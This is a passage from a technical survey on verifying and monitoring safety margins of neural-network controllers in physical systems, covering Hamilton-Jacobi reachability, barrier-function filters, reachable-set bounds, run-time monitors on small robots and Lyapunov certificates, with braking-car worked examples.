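The computation this method requires depends on how complicated the set of unsafe states is, and only indirectly on the number of dimensions. Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated the method on a nine-dimensional problem of avoiding collisions between vehicles and a ten-dimensional problem of driving through a narrow passage.

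*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves that, under technical assumptions, the learned function converges to the true one across all states if the training error goes to zero. In practice, training stops with some error left, so an engineer needs another way to determine how much to trust the learned margin.

### Bounding the network's error by simulation

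The learned function implies a control rule, which is to choose the command that raises *V* fastest. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, test whether states with high learned values are really safe under that rule:

1. The program draws *N* random states whose learned value is above a threshold δ. In the first round, any state qualifies.
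2. It simulates the system from each state under the implied control rule.
3. If any run breaks the limit, the program raises δ to the highest learned value among the failed starting states and draws a new set.
4. If no run breaks the limit, the program stops and accepts every state with a learned value above δ as safe.

The number of states in each round must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1\Big),$$

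where ε is the share of accepted states that may still be unsafe and β is the probability that the random sample was misleading. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives 75,683 simulations, regardless of the number of dimensions.

Lin and Bansal's first example was a car that steers around a circular obstacle of radius 0.25 m. They deliberately stopped training after 8,000 passes instead of 100,000. The procedure ended after four rounds with δ at 0.37, so the network had assigned a failing state a margin larger than the obstacle's radius.

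Suppose the braking car never exceeds 20 m/s. The faulty function still implies full braking, and the highest value it assigns to a failing state is *v*²/16 − *v*²/20, which is 5 m at 20 m/s. Subtracting 5 m from the reported 35 m happens to give the correct 30 m. At 10 m/s with a gap of 15 m, the same correction gives 0 m, although the true margin is 3.75 m.

The procedure establishes only which states are safe, so a corrected value of 12 m does not guarantee that 12 m remain. To bound the distance, an engineer could use the same simulations to find the largest amount by which the learned value exceeds the closest approach. The 0.1% applies to states drawn at random from the accepted set, so a policy that often returns to a badly learned region could encounter unsafe states far more often.

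A few badly learned states can raise δ so far that the procedure discards most of the safe set. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) therefore accepted some failures in the sample in exchange for a weaker guarantee. In a nine-dimensional, three-vehicle problem, lowering the assured safety from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the accepted volume from 0.56 to 0.81. They also proved that this method is equivalent to conformal prediction, the technique that bounds errors in forecasts of the robustness degree.

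### How many dimensions the latest methods reach

Training in *DeepReach* relies on accurate gradients, which are hard to learn when the value function has sharp edges. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids these gradients. Its program tries each control at its upper and lower limits and compares the learned values of the resulting next states. It trains a network for each short time window, working backwards from the horizon, and freezes each network before training the next.

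A test of this method used a quadrotor with 13 state variables that has to fly through a gate. The sampling check accepted 3.65% of the state space as safe for this method and none of it for two earlier methods. The share is small mainly because the quadrotor cannot avoid breaking its speed limits from most random starting states. The learned policy succeeded from 4.8% of random starting states, so the accepted set covers about three quarters of the states from which that policy succeeds.

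Feng and colleagues also trained networks on 40- and 80-dimensional versions of a benchmark with one uncontrollable component and many controllable ones. The networks wrongly classified about 2% of the failing states as successful. This result shows that the training can handle many variables, but it is weaker evidence for a plant in which 80 variables all interact, because the benchmark splits into small parts with a known exact solution.

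A total error rate doesn't show where the errors are. If a network overestimates the car's margin at high speed and underestimates it at low speed, it may still get the total volume of safe states right. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured errors along the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and found some that volume-based measures can miss. Its method also trains without spatial gradients, and its accuracy depended less on the learning rate than that of *DeepReach*-style solvers. The method was tested on systems with up to 40 dimensions.

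Reinforcement learning can also estimate safety values in high dimensions, but it usually discounts the future to keep training stable. Lee and colleagues point out that the learned value then differs from the true one unless the discount factor is close to one, which makes training less stable. A monitor that reports the learned value in metres may therefore no longer be giving the distance of closest approach. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which studies humanoid robots, treats both the sign and the size of the safety value as essential.

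### A cheaper relative: control barrier functions

A control barrier function *h* is positive inside a set of safe states and zero at its edge. At every state in the set, it must satisfy

$$\max_{u}\ \nabla h\cdot f(x,u) \ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where α is a positive constant. The condition requires that some available command keeps *h* from falling faster than a fraction α of its value per second. As *h* gets smaller, so does the permitted rate of fall, so a controller that respects the condition never lets *h* become negative.

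Any function that meets this inequality works, and it may cover only part of the safe states, so an engineer doesn't have to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Because so many functions qualify, the value of *h* is not generally a distance. All four functions in the table, for example, are valid for the braking car.

| Barrier function | Value at 60 m and 20 m/s | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *d* − 5 − *v*²/16 | 30 m | room left under full braking |
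| √(16(*d* − 5)) − *v* | 9.7 m/s | extra speed from which the car could still stop |
| 16(*d* − 5) − *v*² | 480 m²/s² | no direct meaning |
| *d* − 5 − *v*²/12 | 21.7 m | room left when braking at 6 m/s² |

The current distance, *d* − 5, is not a valid barrier function because it falls at rate *v* whatever the brakes do at that instant. Close to the obstacle, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) makes the same point with a car one metre from a wall, where the car is safe if parked but lethal at high speed.

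A suitable function is hard to find for more complicated plants. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) lists this difficulty among the main limitations of barrier methods, along with the risk that no command meets the condition at some states.

### What a safety filter's correction reveals

A safety filter checks each command from the policy against the barrier condition. It lets acceptable commands through and replaces others with the nearest acceptable one. With *h* = *V* and α = 0.5 per second, the car must brake at a rate of at least

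$$a \ge 8\Big(1-\frac{h}{2v}\Big).$$

At the start this is only 2 m/s², so the filter accepts both the old policy's 4 m/s² and the retrained policy's 3.7 m/s². It never corrects the old policy during the stop, but it starts correcting the retrained policy after 1.7 s, by an amount that grows to about 0.6 m/s². While the car is still moving at almost 14 m/s, the correction shows that the policy has become worse.

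The filter also hides part of the deterioration. The car now stops about 3.3 m from the limit, but the retrained policy alone would have stopped it 0.95 m away. An engineer who records only the car's movements would underestimate how much the policy has changed, so the log should include the policy's commands before filtering.

The size of the correction depends on α. With α = 0.2, the filter would require 5.6 m/s² at the start and correct even the old policy by 1.6 m/s². With α = 2, it would never correct the retrained policy. Corrections are therefore useful for comparing policies under the same filter, but neither the size of a correction nor its absence gives the distance to the limit.

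Feng and colleagues built a filter on a learned value function for a simulated racing car. The network takes as input an overhead image of the track with more than 16,000 pixels, along with the car's speed and other measurements. In 50 trials of 40 s, a deliberately poorly tuned controller collided in 56% of runs on familiar tracks and 48% on new ones. With the filter, it never collided. A small physical car collided three times in the first lap without the filter, but completed ten laps without a collision when the filter was on. The results show that such a filter can prevent a poor controller from colliding, but they don't show how accurate the learned margin was.

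Some filters intervene only at the last safe moment. For systems with a finite number of states, Cano and colleagues compute shields that block an action only when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. The shield can also enforce limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) by storing the one, two or three most recent positions, respectively. With 100 possible positions, a jerk limit requires up to a million combinations, so the computation grows much as it does on a grid.

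### Putting the actual policy into the equation

Replacing the best command with the policy's own command turns the Hamilton–Jacobi equation into one for the policy margin:

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V_\pi}{\partial t} + \min_{w}\nabla V_\pi\cdot f\big(x,\pi(x),w\big),\ \ \ell(x)-V_\pi\Big\}=0 .$$

For the policy that brakes at 4 m/s², the solution is *d* − 5 − *v*²/8, which gives 5 m. For the retrained policy, the divisor is 7.4 instead of 8, which gives 0.95 m. Solving on the grid takes as much computation as before, but it must be repeated for each new policy.

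An outdated solution can still provide a warning. If the policy and plant match the equation, no disturbance within the stated range can make *V*<sub>π</sub> fall during operation, because the calculation already allows for the worst one. If the retrained policy drives the car while the monitor uses the old solution, the reading falls from 5 m to 3.6 m in the first second. This fall shows that the policy or the plant has changed, but not how large the error in the margin was.

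A policy that relies on cameras acts on an estimate of the state, which may be wrong. Lin, Pinto and Bansal include this error by treating the camera, the estimator and the controller as one system:

$$\dot x = f\big(x,\ \pi(\hat x),\ w\big), \qquad \hat x = x+e .$$

The calculation uses the worst estimation error *e* within stated bounds, as well as the worst disturbance. For a simple control formula, an exact search can find the worst error. For a neural network, a separate program first bounds every command the network could issue within the error range, and the equation then uses the worst command within those bounds. If estimation errors could make the car's policy brake anywhere between 3.7 and 4.3 m/s², the calculation would use 3.7 throughout and give 0.95 m. Since the true worst case might be less severe, the result can be too low but not too high.

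They applied the method to a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s that must stay within 10 m of the runway's centre. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images from a wing camera, and a simple formula sets the steering. Each value function took at most 2 s to compute on a grid of about a million points. From its starting position, the aircraft was provably safe for error bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors in the test images. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the original steering settings failed, but other settings remained safe.

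This guarantee does not cover the largest 0.32% of the test errors or new kinds of images that produce larger errors. If engineers retrain the vision network, they have to measure its errors again, even though the steering formula has not changed.

The other test used a simulated lunar rover with a neural network controller. In the dark, the rover's position error can grow by 0.1 m per second along each axis until it turns on its headlights. Bounding the network's commands took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and solving the equation took about 20 s. The unsafe region was larger than for the conventional controller that the network had learned to imitate, partly because the imitation was imperfect and partly because the bounds on the network's commands were loose.

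For the conventional controller, Lin, Pinto and Bansal also simulated 10,000 trajectories with random errors from every grid state. These simulations missed many of the unsafe states that they found with the equation. Random errors rarely combine in the worst possible way, so simulation alone can make a policy margin look larger than it is.

For each state, the calculation gives the rover a margin in seconds, which is the longest time the rover can drive without lights before it might enter a state from which it would collide even with perfect position estimates. The network controller had to turn the lights on slightly earlier than the conventional one. After an update to the network, these times would be out of date until the half-hour calculation had run again.

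### What survives a policy update

The best-control margin remains correct after any policy update, as long as the plant, the actuators and the range of disturbances don't change. Weekly and Bayen point out that a filter based on it works no matter how engineers trained the policy. But if worn brakes can deliver only 7 m/s² instead of 8, the true margin drops to 26.4 m while the old table still shows 30 m.

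The equation for the margin does not include the policy, so a worse policy affects the margin only by changing which states the car reaches. The table shows the time from the start of braking until the margin falls below each of three alarm levels.

| Policy's braking | Below 10 m | Below 5 m | Reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² (old) | 2.8 s | never | never |
| 3.7 m/s² (retrained) | 2.4 s | 3.4 s | never |
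| 2 m/s² (faulty) | 1.4 s | 1.8 s | 2.3 s |

An alarm at 10 m would sound at every normal stop. An alarm at 5 m never sounds under the old policy, and under the retrained policy it sounds two seconds before the car comes to rest. Under the faulty policy, the 5 m alarm leaves about 0.4 s for a backup to take over, which may be enough for an automatic brake but not for a human. The 5 m threshold depends on how the old policy behaved, so an engineer who accepts gentler braking would have to choose a new threshold.

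Records from many stops give a better warning than a record from one stop. If the lowest best-control margin per stop falls from about 5 m to about 1 m after an update, the policy has become worse, even if no car has broken the limit. But this works only for situations the policy meets, which for a voltage controller may not include a serious fault.

In some systems, the policy can fail while the best-control margin is still positive. On the two-bus line, the network that never commands more than 0.30 of reactive power reaches its load limit and the voltage collapses while the best-control loading margin is still 0.08.

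## Reachable sets with the neural network in the loop

A margin for the active policy has to reflect the commands that policy would issue. Putting the policy into the Hamilton–Jacobi equation achieves this, but the solver then works through every state on its grid, including many that the system will never visit. Forward reachability computes only the states the system can reach from its present state.

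When a neural network controls the system, the exact reachable set is usually too hard to compute. Programs instead compute an over-approximation, which contains every state the system can reach and usually some that it can't. If this set stays clear of the limit, the system will too.

### One step at a time

A monitor with a plant model and the network's weights works as follows:

1. It describes the present state as a small set, to allow for sensor error.
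2. It bounds the commands that the network could issue anywhere in that set.
3. It passes the states and commands through the plant model, which gives a set containing every possible next state.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 from the new set until it reaches the horizon.
5. It finds the smallest distance from any of these sets to the limit.

If *R̂*<sub>k</sub> is the computed set after *k* steps and ℓ is again the signed distance to the limit, the proven margin is

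$$\hat m = \min_{k}\ \min_{x\in\hat R_k}\ \ell(x).$$

Every real trajectory lies inside the sets, so *m̂* is never larger than the policy margin over the same horizon, whereas the present distance and the best-control margin can be. The bound on *m̂* holds only if the plant model is right and the sets also cover the motion between steps.

Suppose a neural network controls the braking car and brakes at 4 m/s², but the analysis can prove only that the braking stays between 3.8 and 4.2 m/s². The table shows how the reachable sets develop under these bounds and under looser bounds of 3.5 to 4.5 m/s².

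| Time | Speed in m/s (3.8 to 4.2) | Gap in m (3.8 to 4.2) | Gap in m (3.5 to 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 s | 15.8 to 16.2 | 41.9 to 42.1 | 41.8 to 42.3 |
| 2 s | 11.6 to 12.4 | 27.6 to 28.4 | 27.0 to 29.0 |
| 3 s | 7.4 to 8.6 | 17.1 to 18.9 | 15.8 to 20.3 |
| 4 s | 3.2 to 4.8 | 10.4 to 13.6 | 8.0 to 16.0 |
| Standstill | 0 | 7.4 to 12.4 | 2.9 to 15.6 |

With the tighter bounds, the gap never falls below 7.4 m, which proves a margin of at least 2.4 m. The true margin is 5 m. With the looser bounds, the smallest gap is 2.9 m and the lower bound on the margin is −2.1 m, so the analysis cannot prove a positive margin, even though the network and car are the same. It can do so only if its lower bound on braking is above 3.64 m/s².

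The horizon matters as much as the bounds. After two seconds, the two calculations still give 22.6 and 22.0 m, so a monitor with a two-second horizon would report ample room in both cases. It would also report ample room for a policy that was going to break the limit later.

Proving a loading margin requires only a bound on the network's output, without stepping through time. On the two-bus line at a load of 1.2, the network that never commands more than 0.30 of reactive power has a true margin of 0.065. Suppose an analysis proves that it commands at least 0.28 at every voltage between 0.80 and 0.90. The power equations then have a solution up to a load of 1.249, which proves a margin of 0.049. A looser bound of 0.20 gives −0.017, which does not prove a positive margin. Even the tighter bound proves only that an operating point exists, and the controller could still oscillate around it.

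### Why the computed sets are too large

Many control networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. Two of them make a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

For *x* between 0 and 2, the output is always between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound a network, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the computed bounds on their difference are −1 and 2. To reach −1, *x* would have to be 0 in the first term and 2 in the second. Interval arithmetic does not exclude this case because it ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same *x*.

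The same thing happens between the controller and the plant, where the excess builds up from step to step. For example, suppose a controller halves the speed at every step. If the speed is between 10 and 12 m/s, the controller removes 5 to 6 m/s, leaving 5 to 6 m/s. Interval arithmetic also pairs the lowest speed with the largest reduction and the highest speed with the smallest, so it gets a range of 4 to 7 m/s. The true range halves in width at each step, while the computed range grows by half. After ten steps, the true range is 0.002 m/s wide and the computed range is 115 m/s wide.

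The constant-braking car does not have this problem, because weak braking leaves it both closer and faster, so the worst values occur together. But if a policy braked harder when the car was closer or faster, interval arithmetic would combine the highest speed with the gentle braking that the policy uses only at lower speeds.

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, computed reachable sets for a simulated emergency braking system. Its learned controller takes distance and speed as inputs and has layers of 50 and 30 neurons. A second network, with 80 neurons, converts the braking command and the speed into an acceleration. The initial set covered distances of 97 to 97.5 m and speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 m/s. Interval bounds and an older method based on polyhedra both became too loose to use after two steps, or 0.13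 s. Neither method could preserve the relationship between the braking command and the speed when both entered the second network.

### Tighter bounds

Linear bounds replace the two extreme values with two straight lines that depend on the input. If a neuron's input *y* can lie anywhere between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, then

$$\alpha y \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(y)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(y-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

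In the example, the second neuron's input *x* − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so its output lies between α(*x* − 1) and *x*/2. The first neuron outputs *x*, so its output minus the second's lies between *x*/2 and *x* − α(*x* − 1). With α = 1, the upper line is the constant 1 and the bounds are exact. With α = 0, the upper line is *x* and the upper bound is 2. Both choices are valid, so a program can search for the α that gives the tightest bounds.

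*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program, applies such lines to a whole control loop. The program treats the policy, the plant model and the quantity of interest as one chain of elementary operations, and works backwards from the result to the input. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, the routine operation in training a network. The quantity of interest can be any expression made of supported operations, so an engineer can directly compute a lower bound on the distance to the limit.

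Splitting the input range also tightens the bounds, because straight lines fit a curve better over a shorter stretch and more neurons stay either on or off throughout each piece. If the program splits the example at *x* = 1, the second neuron is off in one half and on in the other, and linear bounds are exact in both. Interval arithmetic improves more slowly. Splitting the range in two corrects its lower bound but leaves its upper bound at 2, and each further doubling of the number of pieces halves the excess in the upper bound.

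| Method | Bounds on *f* for *x* from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 to 2 |
| Interval arithmetic, two equal pieces | 0 to 2 |
| Interval arithmetic, four equal pieces | 0 to 1.5 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 0 to 2 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Exact star sets | 0 to 1 |

Halving every input of a ten-input network would produce 1,024 pieces, so the choice of which input to split matters. α,β-CROWN usually splits the input that contributes most to the linear bound, meaning the one with the largest product of slope and range. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

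Star sets keep the controller's commands tied to the states that cause them. A star set describes states as a centre plus multiples of fixed directions,

$$x = c + p_1v_1 + \dots + p_mv_m, \qquad Ap \le b,$$

where the inequality limits the multipliers *p*. For the controller that halves the speed, the speed is 11 + *p* and the reduction is 5.5 + 0.5*p*, with *p* between −1 and 1. Subtracting them gives 5.5 + 0.5*p*, which is exactly the true range of 5 to 6 m/s. When a ReLU could be on or off, the exact version of the method divides the star in two and adds a constraint to each part.

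A zonotope is a star in which each multiplier ranges from −1 to 1 with no other constraints. It therefore takes less computation than a general star, but it can represent only symmetrical shapes with flat sides. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of multipliers, so they can represent curved sets.

A nonlinear plant calls for Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the remaining error. For example, if the speed *v* is 20 + 0.2*p* m/s, with *p* again between −1 and 1, the stopping distance *v*²/8 is 50 + *p* + 0.005*p*² m. A linear Taylor model stores this as 50 + *p* plus an error between 0 and 0.005 m. The term in *p* preserves the dependence on speed, and only the error term loses it.

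Programs often combine these methods, and converting between them can lose information. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) point out that earlier combinations turned the Taylor model into a box before bounding the network. Their program, DiffReach, avoids this step by giving the network's upper and lower lines the same slope. Two parallel lines are equivalent to a linear Taylor model, so DiffReach can represent the controller and the plant in the same format.

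A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near its centre and may fail over a wide set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, therefore use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function across the whole range. For 1/(1 + 25*x*²) between −1 and 1, a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 was 30 million times wider than the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure was only 1.3 times wider.

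The gain in complete control loops was much smaller. Degree-4 Chebyshev polynomials let Xie and Alanwar certify starting sets 5% to 67% wider when the controller network had smooth activation functions. A ReLU controller showed no gain, because the difficulty there comes from a kink rather than a smooth curve.

### When the result is negative

A margin of −2.1 m could mean that the network actually brakes at 3.5 m/s² in some of the states considered, in which case the car can break its limit. The network could also always brake at 4 m/s², with the margin negative only because the bounds are loose. Xie and Alanwar's program returns either "proven" or "unknown", and they stress that "unknown" does not indicate whether the system is safe.

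In one test, a damped oscillator stayed within its limits in all 50,000 simulated runs, but the Taylor sets blew up at step 17 of 100 and the verdict was "unknown". With Chebyshev polynomials of the same degree, the analysis proved the system safe.

α,β-CROWN tries to separate the two explanations by looking for a violation first. It starts from many candidate inputs and moves each one in the direction that makes the result worse. A violation found this way ends the search, since it is a concrete example of danger in the model. Otherwise the program computes bounds for the whole region, and if these are inconclusive it splits the region until it finds a proof, a violation or its time limit. The last outcome leaves an operator with no more than the negative number.

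Fresh measurements during operation can also help, because each time the monitor restarts from the car's measured state, it discards the excess that had built up in its earlier forecasts. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² and the proven bound is 3.5 m/s², the reported margin rises from −2.1 m to zero after 0.8 s and reaches 2.4 m after two seconds. If the car brakes at only 3.5 m/s², the margin stays at −2.1 m. An operator in this example has time to wait and see which case applies, because full braking would still leave more than 20 m after 0.8 s. A monitor that hands over to a backup at the first negative reading does so before the two cases can be told apart.

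The uncertainty also affects comparisons between policies. Tran and colleagues raised the starting speed until they could no longer prove the emergency brake safe. For distances of 50 to 60 m, their search ended at 15 m/s, although by their own formula full braking could stop the car from 35 m/s. The gap may come partly from a cautious safety rule or a poor policy and partly from loose bounds. A retrained network could therefore have a lower proven margin only because it is harder to analyse.

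### How hard exact answers are

Deciding whether any input in a region pushes a ReLU network's output past a threshold is NP-complete. Checking a proposed input takes only one run of the network, but no known algorithm can always find such an input, or rule it out, in time polynomial in the network's size.

The difficulty comes from neurons that could be on or off. The network is linear and easy to analyse within any single on/off pattern, but sixty such neurons allow up to 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, patterns. ReLUs can also act as logic gates. For example, if *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) equals 1 only when both are 1. Any logic puzzle can therefore be written as a question about a network, including puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

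This is a worst case. Small sets of states are often much easier because most neurons stay on or stay off throughout the set. Tran and colleagues save time by first working out each neuron's range, then splitting the set only at neurons whose sign is uncertain.

Feeding the network's commands into a linear plant for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to running a deeper ReLU network, with one copy of the controller for each step. The problem remains NP-complete, but its size grows with the number of steps. In the emergency braking system, the exact method took 12 s for 5 steps and 831 s for 50. An approximate version, which merges all the stars into one box after each step, took 10 s for 5 steps and 104 s for 50. Its bounds were almost identical to the exact ones for the first 45 steps. But 50 steps cover only 3.3 s of driving, so even the approximate version was about 30 times too slow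 to use in a moving car.

For nonlinear plants, Li and colleagues describe the exact reachable set as intractable in general. The set may not have a shape that the program can store. Xie and Alanwar prove that no polynomial zonotope can exactly match the curve of a sigmoid, a common S-shaped activation function.

No algorithm can determine for every network whether the loop will ever reach an unsafe state. A loop built from the saturating function *f* above can simulate any computer program, so such an algorithm could also determine whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. Online monitors avoid this problem by checking only a finite horizon, and proofs for unlimited time rely on certificates.

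### Experiments at run time

*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) presented what it called the first real-time reachability computation on embedded hardware for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. The program ran on ARM processors and small AVR microcontrollers.

Musau and colleagues adapted this method for the F1/10, a model racing car. Their monitor holds the current steering command fixed, so it does not need the network's weights. It begins with ten boxes covering the next second. If time remains, it halves the time step and starts again, which doubles the number of boxes and makes them tighter.

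In contrast, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, included the network in the reachable-set calculation. They used POLAR-Express, a program based on Taylor models, to monitor a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The network had learned a left turn from 100 demonstrations without obstacles. When the reachable set touched an obstacle, a backup controller steered the robot around it.

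| | F1/10 car | TurtleBot |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed future commands | present command held fixed | computed from the network |
| State variables | 4 | 3 |
| Controllers | three networks with 4,685 to 1.6 million parameters, and a linear policy | network with two layers of 64 neurons |
| Hardware for the monitor | Jetson TX2 embedded computer | laptop with an i7 processor |
| Horizon | 1.0 s | 10 steps by default |
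| Time allowed | 10 or 25 ms | 200 ms |
| Time used | about 5 ms or 9 to 11 ms on average | under 200 ms on average with polynomials up to degree 3 |

The F1/10 monitor never analysed the controller networks, so it took about as long for a camera network with 1.6 million parameters as for a network 340 times smaller. With the 25 ms allowance, it missed fewer than 0.1% of its deadlines. The learned controllers ran on a separate computer because the camera network would have used too much of the Jetson's capacity.

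Musau and colleagues ran 1,440 simulations of the car with six randomly placed cones, and it collided in 93. Of these collisions, 53 occurred at the highest speed, 1.5 m/s, with controllers trained by imitation, and a longer horizon eliminated all 53. The other 40 show a different weakness. The backup controller had no safety proof of its own, and the car could enter a state from which every path led to a collision.

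The physical car had no collisions in 80 runs, but the track had no cones and the learned controllers drove only about 9% to 26% of the time. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, so a one-second forecast often touched a wall. Holding the steering fixed in the forecast made this worse, because a car entering a bend would hit the outer wall if it never changed its steering. Musau and colleagues say they want to include the controller in future calculations because of this conservatism.

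Including the network removes that source of false alarms, but each step requires more computation. When Yang and colleagues extended the TurtleBot's forecast from 10 steps to 30, the calculation took longer and the sets became looser. The backup controller's share of the run rose from 27% to 32%. Some of the extra interventions may have been useful early warnings, but Yang and colleagues also attribute premature switching to accumulated overestimation in the sets.

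Both monitors recalculate from the current state every cycle, so they have no table or calibration to replace after a policy update. The F1/10 monitor needs no change, and the TurtleBot monitor needs only the new weights. A new network could still be slower to analyse or give looser bounds, so an engineer would have to recheck the timing.

Graphics processors have since made it feasible to analyze much larger plants. On an RTX 4090, DiffReach took 0.20 s to compute reachable sets for a simulated swarm of six quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, over 100 steps, or two seconds of flight. A single quadrotor with 12 variables took 0.14 s, so having six times as many variables increased the computing time by less than half.

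Shen and Chou compared the swarm's computed sets with 100,000 simulated runs. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as the simulated ones. The swarm may be able to reach some of the extra positions, since random runs seldom include the worst case. The test shows how computation grows with the size of the plant, not the size of the controller.

A ten-joint robot arm was harder even though it had only 40 variables, so the structure of a plant can matter more than its number of variables. The computed range for the arm's tip was 0.84 units wide along one axis, compared with 0.48 in simulation. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the width to 0.74 but raised the computing time from 0.05 to 0.39 s.

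### Tools and competitions

Two yearly competitions test programs of this kind. VNN-COMP covers networks on their own, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) names α,β-CROWN and Marabou as the competition's best performers. ARCH-COMP has a category for plants under neural network control, which is closer to what a margin monitor needs.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers that category's 2025 round, which had five participating tools and 12 benchmark problems. The latest round is covered in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026).

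A tool that succeeds on a benchmark may still be too slow for a running system. Yang and colleagues observed in 2024 that most methods for analysing neural networks in control loops had not been shown to work at run time. In the emergency brake example, the bounds are tight and useful, but the computation finishes long after the car has stopped.

### What remains out of reach

The network in the TurtleBot experiment has only about 4,500 parameters. Musau and colleagues' camera network is about 350 times larger, which is too large for most formal methods, and the F1/10 monitor works with it only because the calculation leaves the network out.

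Camera inputs make reachable sets hard to compute even for small networks, because to predict the next command the monitor would need to know what image the camera will record from every state in the set. Musau and colleagues say it is unclear how to generate such images so that the reachable set is useful. The TurtleBot avoids the problem because its network receives an estimated position and heading, which are also the variables in the plant model. Lin, Pinto and Bansal's runway study avoided it by using test images to bound the vision network's errors.

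Laser range readings fall in between, because a program can calculate them from a map. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study that included them in the loop, but call its setting too simple for run-time requirements.

Over long horizons, the sets can grow without limit. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon for a quadrotor's neural controller to five times its original length, 42% of the test cases ended with sets of infinite volume. Splitting the starting set along the three tilt and heading angles reduced that share to 24%. In the remaining cases, the median volume was still 6.2 times that of densely sampled runs.

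Training can make a network easier to analyse. Shen and Chou penalised large reachable sets during training and got much tighter sets, with only slightly worse tracking or prediction. Only those who train the policy can do this, so an operator who receives a finished network has to accept its bounds.

All of these methods need a plant model, and the guarantee no longer holds if the model is wrong. If worn brakes deliver 10% less than the policy commands, the car slows at 3.6 m/s² and violates its limit by about half a metre, even though the analysis guarantees a margin of 2.4 m. An engineer can add an allowance for model error at every step, but this makes the reachable sets grow faster. Learned plant models have the same limitation, since Shen and Chou's guarantees apply to the model and not to the physical robot. When manufacturers keep their inverter models confidential, a grid operator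 lacks one of the two inputs the calculation needs.

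## Certificates computed in advance, and what retraining does to margins

A reachable-set monitor has to repeat its calculation as the state changes, often faster than its computer can manage. An engineer can do most of that work before the system runs by computing a certificate, a function whose value at a state proves that the system stays safe or stable from that state. The monitor then only has to evaluate the function. The proof can cover all future time, but it applies only to the controller and plant model the engineer analysed.

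### From an offline proof to an online reading

A Lyapunov function *V* gives every state a number, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Suppose an engineer proves that *V* falls at every step from any state, other than the target, where *V*(*x*) is at most *c*. The system then can't leave that region, and it eventually settles at the target. During operation, the margin is

$$m = c - V(x).$$

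Take a chemical reactor whose temperature is *x* °C above its target. Without cooling, the deviation grows by 20% at every time step. A very small learned controller, with a single neuron, removes 5 tanh(*x*/10) degrees per step, so

$$x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) - 5\tanh\!\big(x(k)/10\big).$$

The controller cannot remove more than 5 °C, so it cannot keep up with a large deviation. With *V* = *x*², *V* falls at every step as long as the deviation is below 24.6 °C, which gives *c* = 607. If the reactor also has an operating limit 20 °C above the target, the engineer has to lower *c* to 400.

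Without that operating limit, the margin is 507 at a deviation of 10 °C and 207 at 20 °C. These figures are in squared degrees. Taking square roots first gives the actual room, which is 14.6 and 4.6 °C. For systems with several state variables, engineers often use *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *P* is a matrix and the proven region is an ellipsoid. The distance from the present state to the edge of the region is then at least

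$$\frac{\sqrt{c}-\sqrt{V(x)}}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(P)}},$$

where λ<sub>max</sub> is the largest eigenvalue of *P* and describes how fast *V* rises in its steepest direction. Since *V* never rises inside the region, the same bound holds at every later moment. It is therefore a lower bound on the policy margin to any limit outside the region.

*V* can also be a neural network. Li and colleagues show how the verifier α,β-CROWN can check that such a *V* decreases from every state in a box. The verifier bounds the change in *V* over one step, with the controller and plant model included. A small tolerance allows for the target, where *V* cannot decrease further. The engineer must also choose *c* so that the whole region lies inside the box, because otherwise the system could leave the checked states while *V* is still decreasing.

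### Quadratic constraints on a network's neurons

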